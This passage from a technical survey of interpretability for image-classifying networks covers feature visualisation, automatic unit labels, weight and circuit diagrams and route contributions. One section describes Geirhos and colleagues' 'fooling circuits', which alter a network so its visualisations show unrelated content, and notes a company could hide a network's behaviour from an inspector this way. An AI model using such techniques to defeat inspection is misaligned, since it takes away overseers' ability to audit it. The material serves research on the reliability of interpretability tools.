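Photographs had an advantage because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is fair, since people usually want to know how a network handles natural images. However, the result doesn't show what participants learned. If all nine examples show underwater scenes, a participant can easily choose the underwater photograph without knowing whether the channel responds to fish, coral or the colour blue.

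The task in the 2021 study was harder to solve by judging overall resemblance. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

Examples of any kind raised accuracy only from 60% to about 67%. Always choosing the copy in which less of the main object was covered would have scored about 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowdworkers. In one condition, Zimmermann and colleagues blurred each example photograph except for its most important patch, but this hint didn't help more than ordinary photographs did.

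The squares were rather crude because each, at 90 by 90 pixels, would cover 16% of a standard 224 by 224 image and could hide several features at once. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the channel. Still, generated images were no better than photographs at isolating the cause of a response, which was their supposed advantage.

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues used the easier task to compare nine networks with between 6.8 and 89 million learned values. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Neither bigger networks nor more data made units easier to predict, and units in newer designs were slightly harder to predict than those in InceptionV1. Generated images were less useful than photographs for every network. They were more useful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks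 (small changes to an image designed to mislead a network) than for the standard version, but still less useful than photographs.

The 80% average also depended on easy test photographs, taken from the extremes of each unit's range. When the researchers used test photographs from the 99th percentile instead, accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were generated images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, so the examples gave people little idea of how the unit behaves outside its most extreme responses.

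### What the strongest examples leave out

A unit's strongest examples would still describe it well if the unit affected the network's output mainly on those examples. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this by switching off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time. For each of 50,000 photographs, they measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of error that also takes confidence into account. They then added up the size of the changes, starting with the photographs that activated the channel most.

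| Photographs included | Average share of a channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Strongest 15 | 0.26% |
| Strongest 100 | 1.5% |
| Strongest 1,000 | 10.2% |
| Strongest 5,000 | 31.4% |
| Strongest 25,000 | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 photographs had about nine times the average effect, but with only 15 out of 50,000, they contributed little to the total. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 on each of 15 photographs of snowmobiles and 2 on each of 5,000 photographs of dogs, and its weight to some class is 0.5. It adds 5 points to that class score for each snowmobile photograph and 1 point for each dog photograph, which gives totals of 75 and 5,000. Yet a display of the nine photographs with the highest activations would contain only snowmobiles.

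Real channels can behave like this. One in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. This channel and Yosinski and colleagues' channel for dogs' faces and flowers are both polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

Oikarinen and Weng's percentages count changes in either direction, so thousands of tiny shifts in confidence can add up to a large share even if few of them change a classification. A viewer interested only in changed classifications might get a different ranking. But nine photographs will still miss most of the effect on classifications unless that effect is far more concentrated.

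### How a network can be altered to mislead the viewer

Another weakness of generated images is that a network may process them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) exploit this in *Don't trust your eyes* to make a unit's visualisation show something unrelated to the unit's normal behaviour.

Their "fooling circuit" takes a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier E outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a generated one. The new unit A then combines them, in simplified form, as

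A = max(0, D − k·E) + max(0, F − k·(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number, say 100. For a photograph of a feather with F = 9 and D = 2, E is 1. The first part is max(0, 2 − 100) = 0 and the second is 9, so A behaves exactly like the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, the feather part disappears and A equals D. The program can raise A only by making the image look more like a doughnut.

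Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to rearrange the visualisations of InceptionV1's entire last layer, and to make units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The rearrangement lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The drop occurred because E occasionally misclassifies a photograph as a generated image.

They also made the method produce misleading images without using a classifier. Generated images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units to ResNet-50 that stay at zero for natural images and respond only to activations stronger than those images produce. All 512 channels in one layer then had almost the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use this technique to hide a network's behaviour from an inspector, though the inspector might notice the extra units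 in the architecture.

#### Unaltered networks

Generated images and photographs can take different paths through a network even when nobody has tampered with it. Geirhos and colleagues generated an image for each class of an unmodified InceptionV1 and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

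For roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the generated images scored about 0, meaning that a generated cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is a reasonable reading for the early and middle layers, but an image can produce unusual activations early on and still show correctly what the last layer responds to. A cartoon cat has different edges and textures from a photograph, yet its ears and whiskers may correctly indicate what a unit detects. The comparison is therefore better evidence against using a generated image to trace a computation than against using it to suggest what a unit detects.

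#### What a maximum implies

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the images with the highest and lowest activations, even together with those activations, are not enough to predict a unit's response to other images. Two simple functions illustrate the problem. Let x₁ be the strength of a cat's ears in an image and x₂ the strength of its whiskers, each between 0 and 1:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

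Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 when ears and whiskers are at full strength, and their minimum of 0 when neither is present. A perfect visualisation method would therefore produce the same pictures for f and g. But for ears without whiskers, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1, so someone who knew only the two extremes couldn't tell whether the response would be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof covers neural networks as well as much simpler functions. Without further knowledge of the function, the best guaranteed prediction for a new image is halfway between the function's minimum and maximum, which the viewer could have guessed without seeing any pictures. The guarantee improves if the function is a straight line with a single input, or if the viewer knows that it changes slowly from one image to the next.

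The theorem concerns what visualisations can guarantee, and trained networks may be more regular than the worst case. Borowski and colleagues' participants reached 82% accuracy with generated images, which would be hard to explain if the images held no information. The theorem does rule out treating a visualisation as proof of how a unit responds to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and viewing them alongside photographs, though they note that the photographs that activate a network most strongly can also mislead.

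### Newer pictures

Most later methods try to make the images more natural. According to the survey of the field in *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), DiffExplainer and DEXTER do this by adjusting an image generator's text prompt instead of pixels. The generator produces a realistic picture, the network processes it, and the program changes the prompt to raise the unit's activation. Realistic pictures are easier to recognise and may take a more normal path through the network. But the generator adds details of its own. If it nearly always draws skiers on snow, the viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the skier or the snow.

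*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes EnergyDPS, which aims to avoid both unnatural images and hand-designed constraints. It still relies on the idea of a preferred image, so the theorem applies to it as well.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that look as different as possible but keep a unit's activation high, which shows some of the range of things the unit responds to. The search needs no derivatives, but it doesn't always succeed. In ordinary ResNet-50, it met its stopping condition in 67% of runs for one intermediate layer and only 27% for a later one, compared with 88% and 89% in a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. The pictures for these hidden units were judged by eye, so it is unclear whether they would do better than photographs in a prediction test.

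### From pictures to labels

A person can't study pictures for all 26,560 channels of ResNet-50. Automatic labels make units searchable, but each label replaces a set of images with a few words, so its quality depends on where the words come from.

#### Network Dissection

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a channel's feature maps with photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. The program finds the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges each map to the size of its photograph and marks the areas above that threshold. For every concept c, it then calculates the overlap as intersection over union:

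IoU(c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where M(x) is the marked area in photograph x, L(x) is the area that people outlined as c, and the sums run over the photographs. If the channel marks 5,000 pixels, lamps cover 4,000 and the two share 1,500, the overlap is 1,500 / 7,500 = 0.2. The channel gets the label with the highest overlap, and Bau and colleagues count it as a detector if the value is above 0.04.

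That limit is stricter than it looks because the fixed 0.5% restricts how high the overlap can go. If sky covers 10% of all pixels, a channel that marks only sky can reach an overlap of at most 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. The 0.5% threshold also means that the label describes only the channel's strongest responses.

Later versions relax some of these limits. Compositional Explanations can combine concepts, as in "cat OR dog", and a clustered version divides a unit's activations into five ranges and labels each separately. They can still only use concepts that people have outlined.

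#### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect does not need outlines. It uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, to score how well each word in a long list fits each photograph. The program then looks for the word whose scores best follow the unit's activations across the photographs.

Suppose a unit has activations of 9, 7 and 1 for three photographs. If "snow" scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 for them, and "dog" scores 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, the unit gets the label "snow". The standard version uses only the 100 photographs that activate the unit most strongly, which account for about 1.5% of a ResNet-50 channel's effect in Oikarinen and Weng's measurement. CLIP's mistakes about the photographs can also end up in the labels.

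#### Descriptions from language models

Other programs write their own descriptions. MILAN, from 2022, uses a small captioning model, trained on descriptions that people wrote, to describe a unit from the 15 images that activate it most strongly. Describe-and-Dissect uses one model to describe crops of the strongest images and a language model to summarise the descriptions. MAIA is closer to how a careful person would investigate a unit, because it gives a language model tools to run its own experiments, such as editing an image and checking whether the activation changes.

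LINE, a method from Zaigrajew and colleagues, also tests candidate labels. A language model suggests a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores and suggests a new concept, for ten rounds. It might combine "strawberry" and "cherry" into "red fruit", for example. One unit was first labelled "pool table", but "weightlifting" activated it more strongly.

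#### Several concepts with weights

Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations address the problem of moderate activations by describing a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …. The program chooses the concepts and weights to predict the unit's activation on all the photographs, including those that barely activate it. A weighted sum is less convenient than a single word, but it gives a numerical prediction for every new photograph, so anyone can check how well it fits.

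### How good the labels are

Researchers have often tested labels by showing people a unit's strongest images and asking whether the label fits. This method can't detect a label that is too broad. If a unit responds only to dalmatians, the label "animal" fits all its strongest images, even though most animals don't activate it.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead measure the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept across all images. Having three people check every image would cost about $600 for one label of one unit. Errors also matter a great deal when a concept is rare. The crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if 50 out of 50,000 photographs show lizards, a single crowdworker would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

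The researchers therefore showed people mainly the images that most affect the correlation, and combined several answers statistically. This reduced the estimated cost of their full comparison from $108,000 to $720. Linear explanations performed best overall, ahead of recent methods based on language models. Oikarinen and Weng developed the linear method and also worked on this comparison, so an independent test would be welcome. But they had good reason to expect the result, because their method fits the whole range of activations, while most competing methods fit only the highest ones.

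Zaigrajew and colleagues report better results for LINE on the CoSy benchmark, which generates images of each label and compares the unit's responses to them with its responses to control images. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97, against 0.88 for the next-best method. A score of 0.97 means that an image of the labelled concept activates the unit more than a control image in 97% of comparisons. However, LINE chooses its labels by how strongly generated images activate the unit, which is very similar to what CoSy measures. The main comparison also leaves out linear explanations, so the two studies don't show which method is better.

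The labels look much weaker on another measure in the same study, the correlation between a unit's activations and how well its label fits each image, as judged by a model similar to CLIP. On that network, the correlation averaged only about 0.08 for LINE and between 0.03 and 0.07 for the other three methods. Rare concepts and noisy judgements can lower the correlation even for a good label. Still, a label can identify images that strongly activate a unit but explain very little of the unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

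Showing images that a label should exclude can make the label more precise. Borowski and colleagues found that people tended to do better when they also saw images that barely activate a unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies a related idea to automatic labelling by giving contrasting examples to the model that proposes the labels.

A different problem is that units in early layers are hard to label. In a test of its own labelling method, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that randomly assigned labels scored about 0.5 for the first two groups of layers, partly because no concept on the list made much difference to the units' responses. The list included colours and textures, but a channel that detects a faint diagonal edge has no everyday name. In the first layer, a picture of the filter describes a channel better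 than any label does.

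## Showing the connections between units

Pictures and labels describe one unit at a time, so they don't show how a network builds a car detector out of units that respond to wheels and windows. A viewer has to look at the connections to see that. Most diagrams draw a connection as a line, but a connection in a convolutional network contains more information than a line can show.

### A grid of weights behind every line

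Each second-layer filter in Harley's digit reader is a stack of six 5 by 5 grids of weights, one per incoming channel. The layer has 16 filters and therefore 96 grids, each linking one incoming channel to one outgoing channel.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) shows such a grid as a small picture with one cell per weight. The top left cell shows how the outgoing channel reacts when the incoming channel is active a little above and to the left. A positive weight raises the outgoing sum (excitation), and a negative weight lowers it (inhibition). To show both, a designer can use a neutral colour for zero, a different colour for each sign and the same range in both directions, so that 0.3 and −0.3 look equally strong.

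Reducing the grid to one line means replacing all its weights with one number. A common choice for the line's thickness is the norm:

‖W‖ = √(Σ w(m, n)²),

where the sum runs over all the cells. Suppose that windows in the upper part of a filter excite a car detector and windows in the lower part inhibit it. The table compares a simplified 3 by 3 version of this grid with three others.

| Grid | Norm | Sum of the weights |
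|---|---|---|
| Top row 1, middle row 0, bottom row −1 | 2.45 | 0 |
| Top row −1, middle row 0, bottom row 1 | 2.45 | 0 |
| All nine weights about 0.82 | 2.45 | 7.35 |
| Centre 2.45, the rest 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

All four lines would be equally thick. But if the window channel has an activation of 1 along the top row and 0 elsewhere, the first grid adds 3 to the outgoing sum and the second subtracts 3. Using the sum of the weights instead of the norm would make both of those lines disappear. This problem doesn't arise in a fully connected layer, because each pair of neurons has only one weight.

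### Labelling and compressing the grids

A grid shows where the incoming channel has to be active, but not what that channel detects. Voss and colleagues therefore place feature visualisations of the two channels next to it. They compare these pictures to the variable names a programmer makes up while reverse-engineering a compiled program. A feature visualisation that misrepresents its channel can lead someone to misread the grid, just as a wrong variable name can mislead the programmer.

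For two families of related channels, such as curve detectors for different orientations, Voss and colleagues arrange all the grids in a table with one row or column per channel. This works for a dozen channels but not for hundreds. The simplest way to shrink the table is to show only the grids with the largest weights. However, if every channel has an activation of 1, 200 channels with weights of 0.02 together add 4 to a sum, while one channel with a weight of 1 adds only 1. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of a network's behaviour depends on these small weights.

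Another way is to look for channels that a filter treats alike. If its weights for channels A, B and C are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 at every position, one grid and three numbers can replace the three grids without loss. Real weights follow such patterns only roughly, so a program looks for the few patterns that fit best. Voss and colleagues use a form of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) for this.

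Their best example is a group of six channels in InceptionV1 that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. The earlier layer they examine has 192 channels, so a complete drawing would need 6 × 192 = 1,152 grids. Two factors, one for fine texture and one for coarse texture, capture most of what these grids contain and reduce the number to 12. Each factor is a weighted group of channels, and the five strongest channels in the fine-texture factor have weights from 0.93 to 0.55.

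With three factors, a program can also draw a whole filter as one picture by showing the factors in red, green and blue. The picture quickly shows whether training has produced any spatial structure, but not what the filter detects. Voss and colleagues saw filters made of horizontal bands in the last layers of networks that average each map into a single number before classifying.

A factor may mix several unrelated things, just as a unit can. A factor's effect on the next layer is also harder to work out, because the network applies ReLU to each channel and not to each factor. If every unit has different factors, the viewer can't easily combine the drawings into a picture of the whole network.

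### Multiplying weights through a layer

Two units may also have an important connection that runs through a layer in between. InceptionV1, for example, has narrow "bottleneck" layers that compress many channels into a few to save computation. These few channels tend to be polysemantic, so it often makes more sense to skip them and show the connections between the wider layers on either side.

Voss and colleagues do this with expanded weights, which they get by multiplying the weights of successive layers together. A network with two inputs, two intermediate neurons and two outputs shows how it works. In these matrices each row lists one neuron's incoming weights, and a semicolon separates the rows:

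W₁ = [1, −1; −1, 1], W₂ = [1, 1; 1, −1].

The expanded weight from an input to an output is the sum over all routes between them, and each route counts as the product of its weights. From the first input to the second output there are two routes, which give 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. Doing this for every pair gives

W₂W₁ = [0, 0; 2, −2].

The first output therefore appears to ignore both inputs, and the second appears to compare them. Convolution grids combine in a similar way, so two successive 3 by 3 filters produce a 5 by 5 grid of expanded weights. A program can calculate expanded weights as derivatives after replacing ReLU and other non-linear steps with the closest linear ones.

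Expanding the weights can reveal a simple pattern. In InceptionV1, channel 208 of the layer mixed3b receives its strongest weights from five channels that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that channel 208 detects a lack of colour in the centre.

However, expanded weights leave out ReLU, which can make them badly wrong. If the inputs in the example are 3 and 1, the intermediate sums are 2 and −2, and ReLU turns the −2 into 0. Both outputs then receive a sum of 2, whereas the expanded weights predict 0 and 4. The first output measures how far apart the inputs are, whichever is larger. Its expanded weights are zero because each input excites it when that input is the larger and inhibits it when that input is the smaller, and the two effects cancel.

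Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in channel 345 of mixed3b, which detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture whichever side the fine texture is on. A fine-texture channel two layers back strongly affects it, but the expanded weights between the two channels are close to zero. As one remedy, they suggest calculating the derivative for a particular image. In the example, this gives weights of 1 and −1 for the inputs (3, 1), and −1 and 1 for the inputs (1, 3). The drawback is that the connection then depends on the image.

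### Reading a car detector from its weights

The best-known circuit in InceptionV1 ends in unit 447 of the layer mixed4c, the car detector that can be looked up in OpenAI's Microscope. Olah and colleagues worked out the circuit by hand in 2020. According to *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), feature visualisations suggested that the unit detects cars. Olah and colleagues then took the three channels of the previous layer with the largest weights to the unit, and the visualisations of those channels showed wheels, windows and car bodies.

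The grids also show how the parts are arranged. Windows excite the unit in the upper part of the filter and inhibit it in the lower part, while wheels do the opposite. Voss and colleagues confirm the broad pattern with a different visualisation. For each position in the filter, they generate one image for all the incoming channels together, weighted as they are at that position. The images show windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower part.

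Suppose the window channel uses the first simplified grid from the table and the wheel channel uses the second, and an upright car produces an activation of 1 for windows along the top row and for wheels along the bottom row. The sum is 3 + 3 = 6. An upside-down car gives −6, which ReLU turns into 0. A scrapyard with windows and wheels in every position also sums to 0, although both channels are more active than they are for the car.

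People are good at finding sensible stories in pictures, so this explanation needs evidence that doesn't come from looking at weights. Rajaram and colleagues provide some. They ran the network on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and used a program to choose five channels in each of three layers by how much they affected one another. The chosen channels included unit 447 and all three of its inputs. Since mixed4b has 512 channels, a random choice of five would almost never include the right three.

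They also replaced the activations along the program's circuit with those from a picture of a banana. This changed the network's output for sports cars more than doing the same to random channels or to a circuit chosen by the size of the weights.

These results support the claim that the channels respond to cars and influence the car classes. They provide little evidence about whether the arrangement of windows above wheels matters, because the program ignored positions when it chose the channels. A direct test would be to turn photographs of cars upside down, or move the wheels above the windows, and check whether the activation of unit 447 drops.

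### A possible route and an actual influence

A large weight makes a strong influence possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the effect on a given image also depends on the sending channel's activation and on later ReLUs. Weights can also change size without changing the network's output. Multiplying all the weights into a channel, and its bias, by 10 makes the channel's activations ten times as large, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the weights out of the channel are then divided by 10, every class score stays the same, but a drawing of the weights would show much thicker lines into the channel and much thinner lines out of it. Multiplying each weight by the sending channel's activation corrects the lines out of the channel, where the two changes cancel, but not the lines into it. To correct those as well, a tool would have to follow each connection's effect through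 to a class score.

Rajaram and colleagues' program scores a connection by multiplying the sending channel's activation by the receiving channel's sensitivity and averaging the result over a set of images. To choose the channels, it starts from a rough guess and goes back and forth through the layers. In each layer, it keeps the channels whose connections to those already chosen in neighbouring layers have the highest total scores. It stops when the choice no longer changes.

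To test the method on a network whose intermediate concepts they knew, they pasted pairs of photographs onto a plain background. One class was a tabby cat next to pyjamas, and another was a tabby next to a joystick. They made 20 such classes from 10 kinds of object and retrained InceptionV1 to recognise them. To find the channels for tabbies, they ran the program on 25 images of two tabbies each. They then blocked the signal between the first two layers of the chosen circuit and measured accuracy on the classes with a tabby.

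Blocking random channels or the channels with the largest weights had a negligible effect on accuracy. Blocking the most active channels lowered accuracy significantly, and blocking the program's circuit lowered it much more. The program often did not choose the most active channels, which suggests that many of these channels respond strongly without affecting the output much.

The damage from blocking a circuit was also specific. When Rajaram and colleagues blocked the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer.

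The failure of circuits built from the largest weights shouldn't count too heavily against reading circuits by hand. Olah and colleagues began with a unit they already believed to detect cars and followed the weights from there. Rajaram and colleagues don't explain how, or whether, they tied their weight-based circuits to a concept. If they took the channels with the largest weights overall, there was little reason to expect those channels to relate to tabbies.

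Rajaram and colleagues also tried a practical use. CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if someone overlays text naming the wrong colour. Removing a circuit for text raised its accuracy on such images from 3% to 87%. The researchers tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes to reach that figure, so accuracy on new images might be a little lower.

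### Merging units and bundling lines

CNNVis, which Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) present in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, groups units by their activations, while its lines still show weights. The program calculates each unit's average activation for every class, which gives a list of ten numbers if there are ten classes, and then groups units with similar lists. It draws only one layer from each stretch between two pooling layers, unless the user expands the stretch.

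In CNNVis, a node is a cluster of units, and an edge summarises all the weights between two clusters. CNNVis averages the positive and negative weights separately, since a single average would be misleading when weights such as 2 and −2 cancel out. It draws the two averages as separate curves, green for positive and red for negative, which many colour-blind people have trouble telling apart. The averages also don't record position, so windows above and windows below look the same.

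Even between clusters there are too many curves. The developers first tried bundling curves that run close together on the screen, but the experts who tested the tool found that this mixed strong and weak connections. The final version starts with the largest weight and collects all the edges of similar strength. Among these it looks for a set of incoming clusters that all connect to the same set of outgoing clusters. It draws these edges as a bundle that meets at a small rectangle, removes them from the list and repeats until the remaining weights fall below a threshold. The user sees the weaker edges only on request.

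The TU Wien project bundles connections in a way that hides which neuron connects to which. CNNVis also bundles connections, but the viewer can still work out each one because every incoming cluster in a bundle connects to every outgoing cluster with about the same strength.

The developers tested CNNVis through case studies with experts, using networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One expert had changed a network's final layer and training objective, and training had got stuck. When he coloured the edges by how much the weights were changing, they were almost invisible except in the top two layers. He then coloured the edges by weight and saw that the weights were overwhelmingly negative.

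This explained the problem. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so negative weights produce negative sums, which the next ReLU turns into zeros. A neuron whose output is zero doesn't get its weights updated, so the network couldn't recover. The expert added batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the sums before each ReLU. The network then trained to an error of 9.43%, lower than the 11.33% of the original design.

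In another case, doubling the number of convolutional layers raised the error to 14.77%. CNNVis showed several layers in a row with almost entirely positive weights. Positive weights and non-negative inputs give positive sums, which ReLU doesn't change, so together these layers computed little more than a single weighted sum.

The successful repair is good evidence that the first diagnosis was right. It is weaker evidence that the tool was necessary, because a printed count of negative weights and inactive neurons would have shown the same thing. However, the expert said he had already spent a long time printing debugging information and had given up. Three of the six experts were also co-authors of the paper, so this wasn't an independent test.

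### Counting influences over a class

CNNVis draws the same weights for every class, but Summit, a browser tool by Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), draws a separate graph for each of the 1,000 classes of InceptionV1. Each node is a channel, and a line between two channels means that one often strongly influenced the other in photographs of that class.

To find the nodes, the program runs every photograph of the class through the network and takes the maximum of each channel's feature map. For each photograph, it marks the most active channels in a layer, stopping when they account for 3% of the layer's total activation. A channel's importance is the number of photographs in which it was marked.

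To measure the connection between two channels, the program computes the incoming channel's contribution to the outgoing channel's sum, the same kind of intermediate map that CNN Explainer displays, and takes the map's maximum value. For each outgoing channel, it then marks the five incoming channels with the highest maximums. The thickness of a line shows the number of photographs in which the program marked that connection.

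This still leaves a few hundred thousand edges. To reduce them, the program uses a version of PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A channel scores highly if it is important for the class and has strong connections to other channels that score highly. In each layer, the program keeps the highest-scoring channels, which together account for 7.5% of the layer's total score, and drops the rest along with their edges.

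The graph for tench, a fish, contains many channels for hands, fingers and people, and no fish detector before the middle layers. This is because most of the tench photographs in the training data show someone holding a catch. Hohman and colleagues then looked at lionfish, which people avoid holding because of their venomous spines, and found no channels for people in that graph.

Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network's tench classification depends on people detectors. This is plausible, but the graph doesn't prove it. If most tench photographs contain hands, a channel for hands will be active in them whether or not it affects the score for tench. The lionfish comparison has the same weakness, because photographs without people contain nothing to activate those channels. Switching off the hand channels and measuring the score for tench would settle the question, but they report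 no such test. Their evidence consists of examples they found while exploring.

Counting the top channels also favours channels that are always active. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that responded to irrelevant things, such as the frame of the image, and appeared important for many classes. They removed these by hand and recomputed all the graphs.

Summit also leaves out inhibition. If all the weights from a channel are negative, its contribution to the sum is never positive, so it will hardly ever rank in the top five. If a channel has both positive and negative weights, as the window channel does for the car detector, the maximum reflects only the excitation. Hohman and colleagues compare the graphs for black and brown bears and find separate channels for black and brown fur. If brown fur also lowered the activation of a black bear detector, Summit wouldn't show it.

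### Concepts as nodes

Summit's nodes are single channels, which is awkward when a channel responds to several things or when several channels share one concept. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) instead uses groups of similar image regions as nodes. The program takes 50 photographs of a class and divides each into regions where a layer's activations are alike. It cuts out each region, blanks everything around it, runs it through the network again and groups the regions that produce similar activations. The user sees a few regions from each group as examples.

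An edge measures whether an earlier concept helps to produce a later one. The program first finds the direction in the earlier layer that best separates regions of the earlier concept from random images. Then it takes each region of the later concept and calculates whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later group. The strength of the edge is the share of regions for which it would. If a step helps for 45 regions out of 50, the edge has a strength of 0.9. (The published formula has the opposite sign, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

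This number measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. A small push in the right direction for every region gives an edge a value of 1, while a large push for only half of them gives 0.5. The program repeats the calculation with different sets of random images and removes edges that a t-test does not distinguish from chance. The t-test also measures consistency, so a dark line in the graph may represent a weak effect.

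Kowal and colleagues tested the nodes and edges separately. To test the nodes, they subtracted a concept's direction from the activations in four layers and measured accuracy on 50 classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, but this is a fairly easy test to pass, since a random combination of hundreds of channels may have little to do with the class. To test the edges, they averaged the strengths along all routes from a concept to the class. Concepts with stronger routes tended to get higher class scores when the network's input contained only their regions. This supports the edge strengths as a whole, but an individual edge could still be wrong.

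In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebars matched concepts in the tricycle graph, while the folding hood matched concepts in the rickshaw graph from the second of the network's four stages onwards. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the hood and the background may have caused the mistake. Editing the hood out of the photograph would be a simple way to check this. The program takes about 15 minutes to make a graph of four layers and 36 hours for a graph of all layers, so drawing every class in full isn't practical.

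### Choosing edges by testing them

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make these graphs more specific or to choose edges by their measured effect. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) criticises Rajaram and colleagues' method for merging whatever a set of example images has in common into a single circuit. It aims to find a separate circuit for each concept in an image, including concepts unrelated to the class. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) instead extracts the connections behind each output category in networks such as AlexNet.

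*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) applies activation patching to vision transformers. The circuit's nodes are components of the network, and its edges are the signals that components pass to each other through the shortcuts between layers. The method uses pairs of images, one with the object and one with the evidence for it removed. It runs the network on the first image but replaces the signal on one edge with the signal from the second. If the classification barely changes, the method can drop that edge. It then checks the remaining circuit by using it to steer the network's behaviour.

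An edge chosen in this way has a measured effect on the classification, whereas an edge with a large weight or a high count in Summit may not affect it. But patching one edge at a time can miss redundant edges. If two connections carry the same information and either is sufficient, replacing just one changes nothing, so both may look unnecessary.

### Routes that cancel

A graph can also hide strong effects that cancel each other out. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, therefore measure complete routes from the input to the output. Their method assigns each route a share of the difference between the output for the actual image and the output for a baseline, such as a black image. The shares add up exactly to that difference.

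In a small, fully connected network for recognising digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, one neuron in the first layer was active for images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Many of the 128 × 128 = 16,384 routes from that neuron to the score were strong, but the positive and negative ones cancelled almost perfectly. A diagram with one number per neuron would have made this neuron look irrelevant.

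Liu, Ganguli and colleagues also report that routes give a more compact description than neurons, because the share of routes needed to reproduce the first neuron's effects is about 100 times smaller than the share of later neurons needed. But there are 64 times as many routes as neurons in the two later layers, so the number of items to draw is only about a third smaller.

One visualisation of a model of the mouse retina, a small convolutional network, draws the routes between channels as lines. The width of a line shows the route's contribution rather than its weight. Red means positive and blue means negative, whereas in CNNVis red means negative. Two layers of 16 channels each give 256 routes, and three of them were enough to reproduce what one output cell was responding to at a given moment, with a correlation of 0.95. Davis (2025), in *Visualizing Interpretability*, proposes a similar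 display in which bands of varying width run through the layers, but has built only a mock-up.

Large networks have far too many routes to list. VGG16 has about 2 × 10³¹, counting one for each way of picking one channel from each of its 13 convolutional layers. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues' search finds the strongest routes without listing the rest. Running on a laptop, it handled a fully connected network with about 10²⁸ routes. They haven't yet tried it on a convolutional network for photographs.

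## Measuring how much a unit contributes to a class score

A diagram of connections shows which units can affect a class score, but not how much each unit contributed to the score for a particular image. It is easiest to start with the last layer, because the contributions there can be calculated exactly.

### An exact answer in the last layer

ResNet-50 and many other networks average each feature map of the last convolutional layer into one number and calculate the class scores from these averages. The score of class c is

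s_c = b_c + Σ w(k, c) · m(k),

where m(k) is the mean activation of unit k, w(k, c) is its weight to class c, b_c is the bias, and the sum runs over the units of the layer. Each unit therefore contributes its weight times its mean activation, and these contributions plus the bias make up the whole score. The table shows an example with three units, two classes and no bias.

| Unit | Mean activation | Weight to A | Contribution to A | Weight to B | Contribution to B | Contribution to A minus B |
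|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | | 0.6 | 0.9 |

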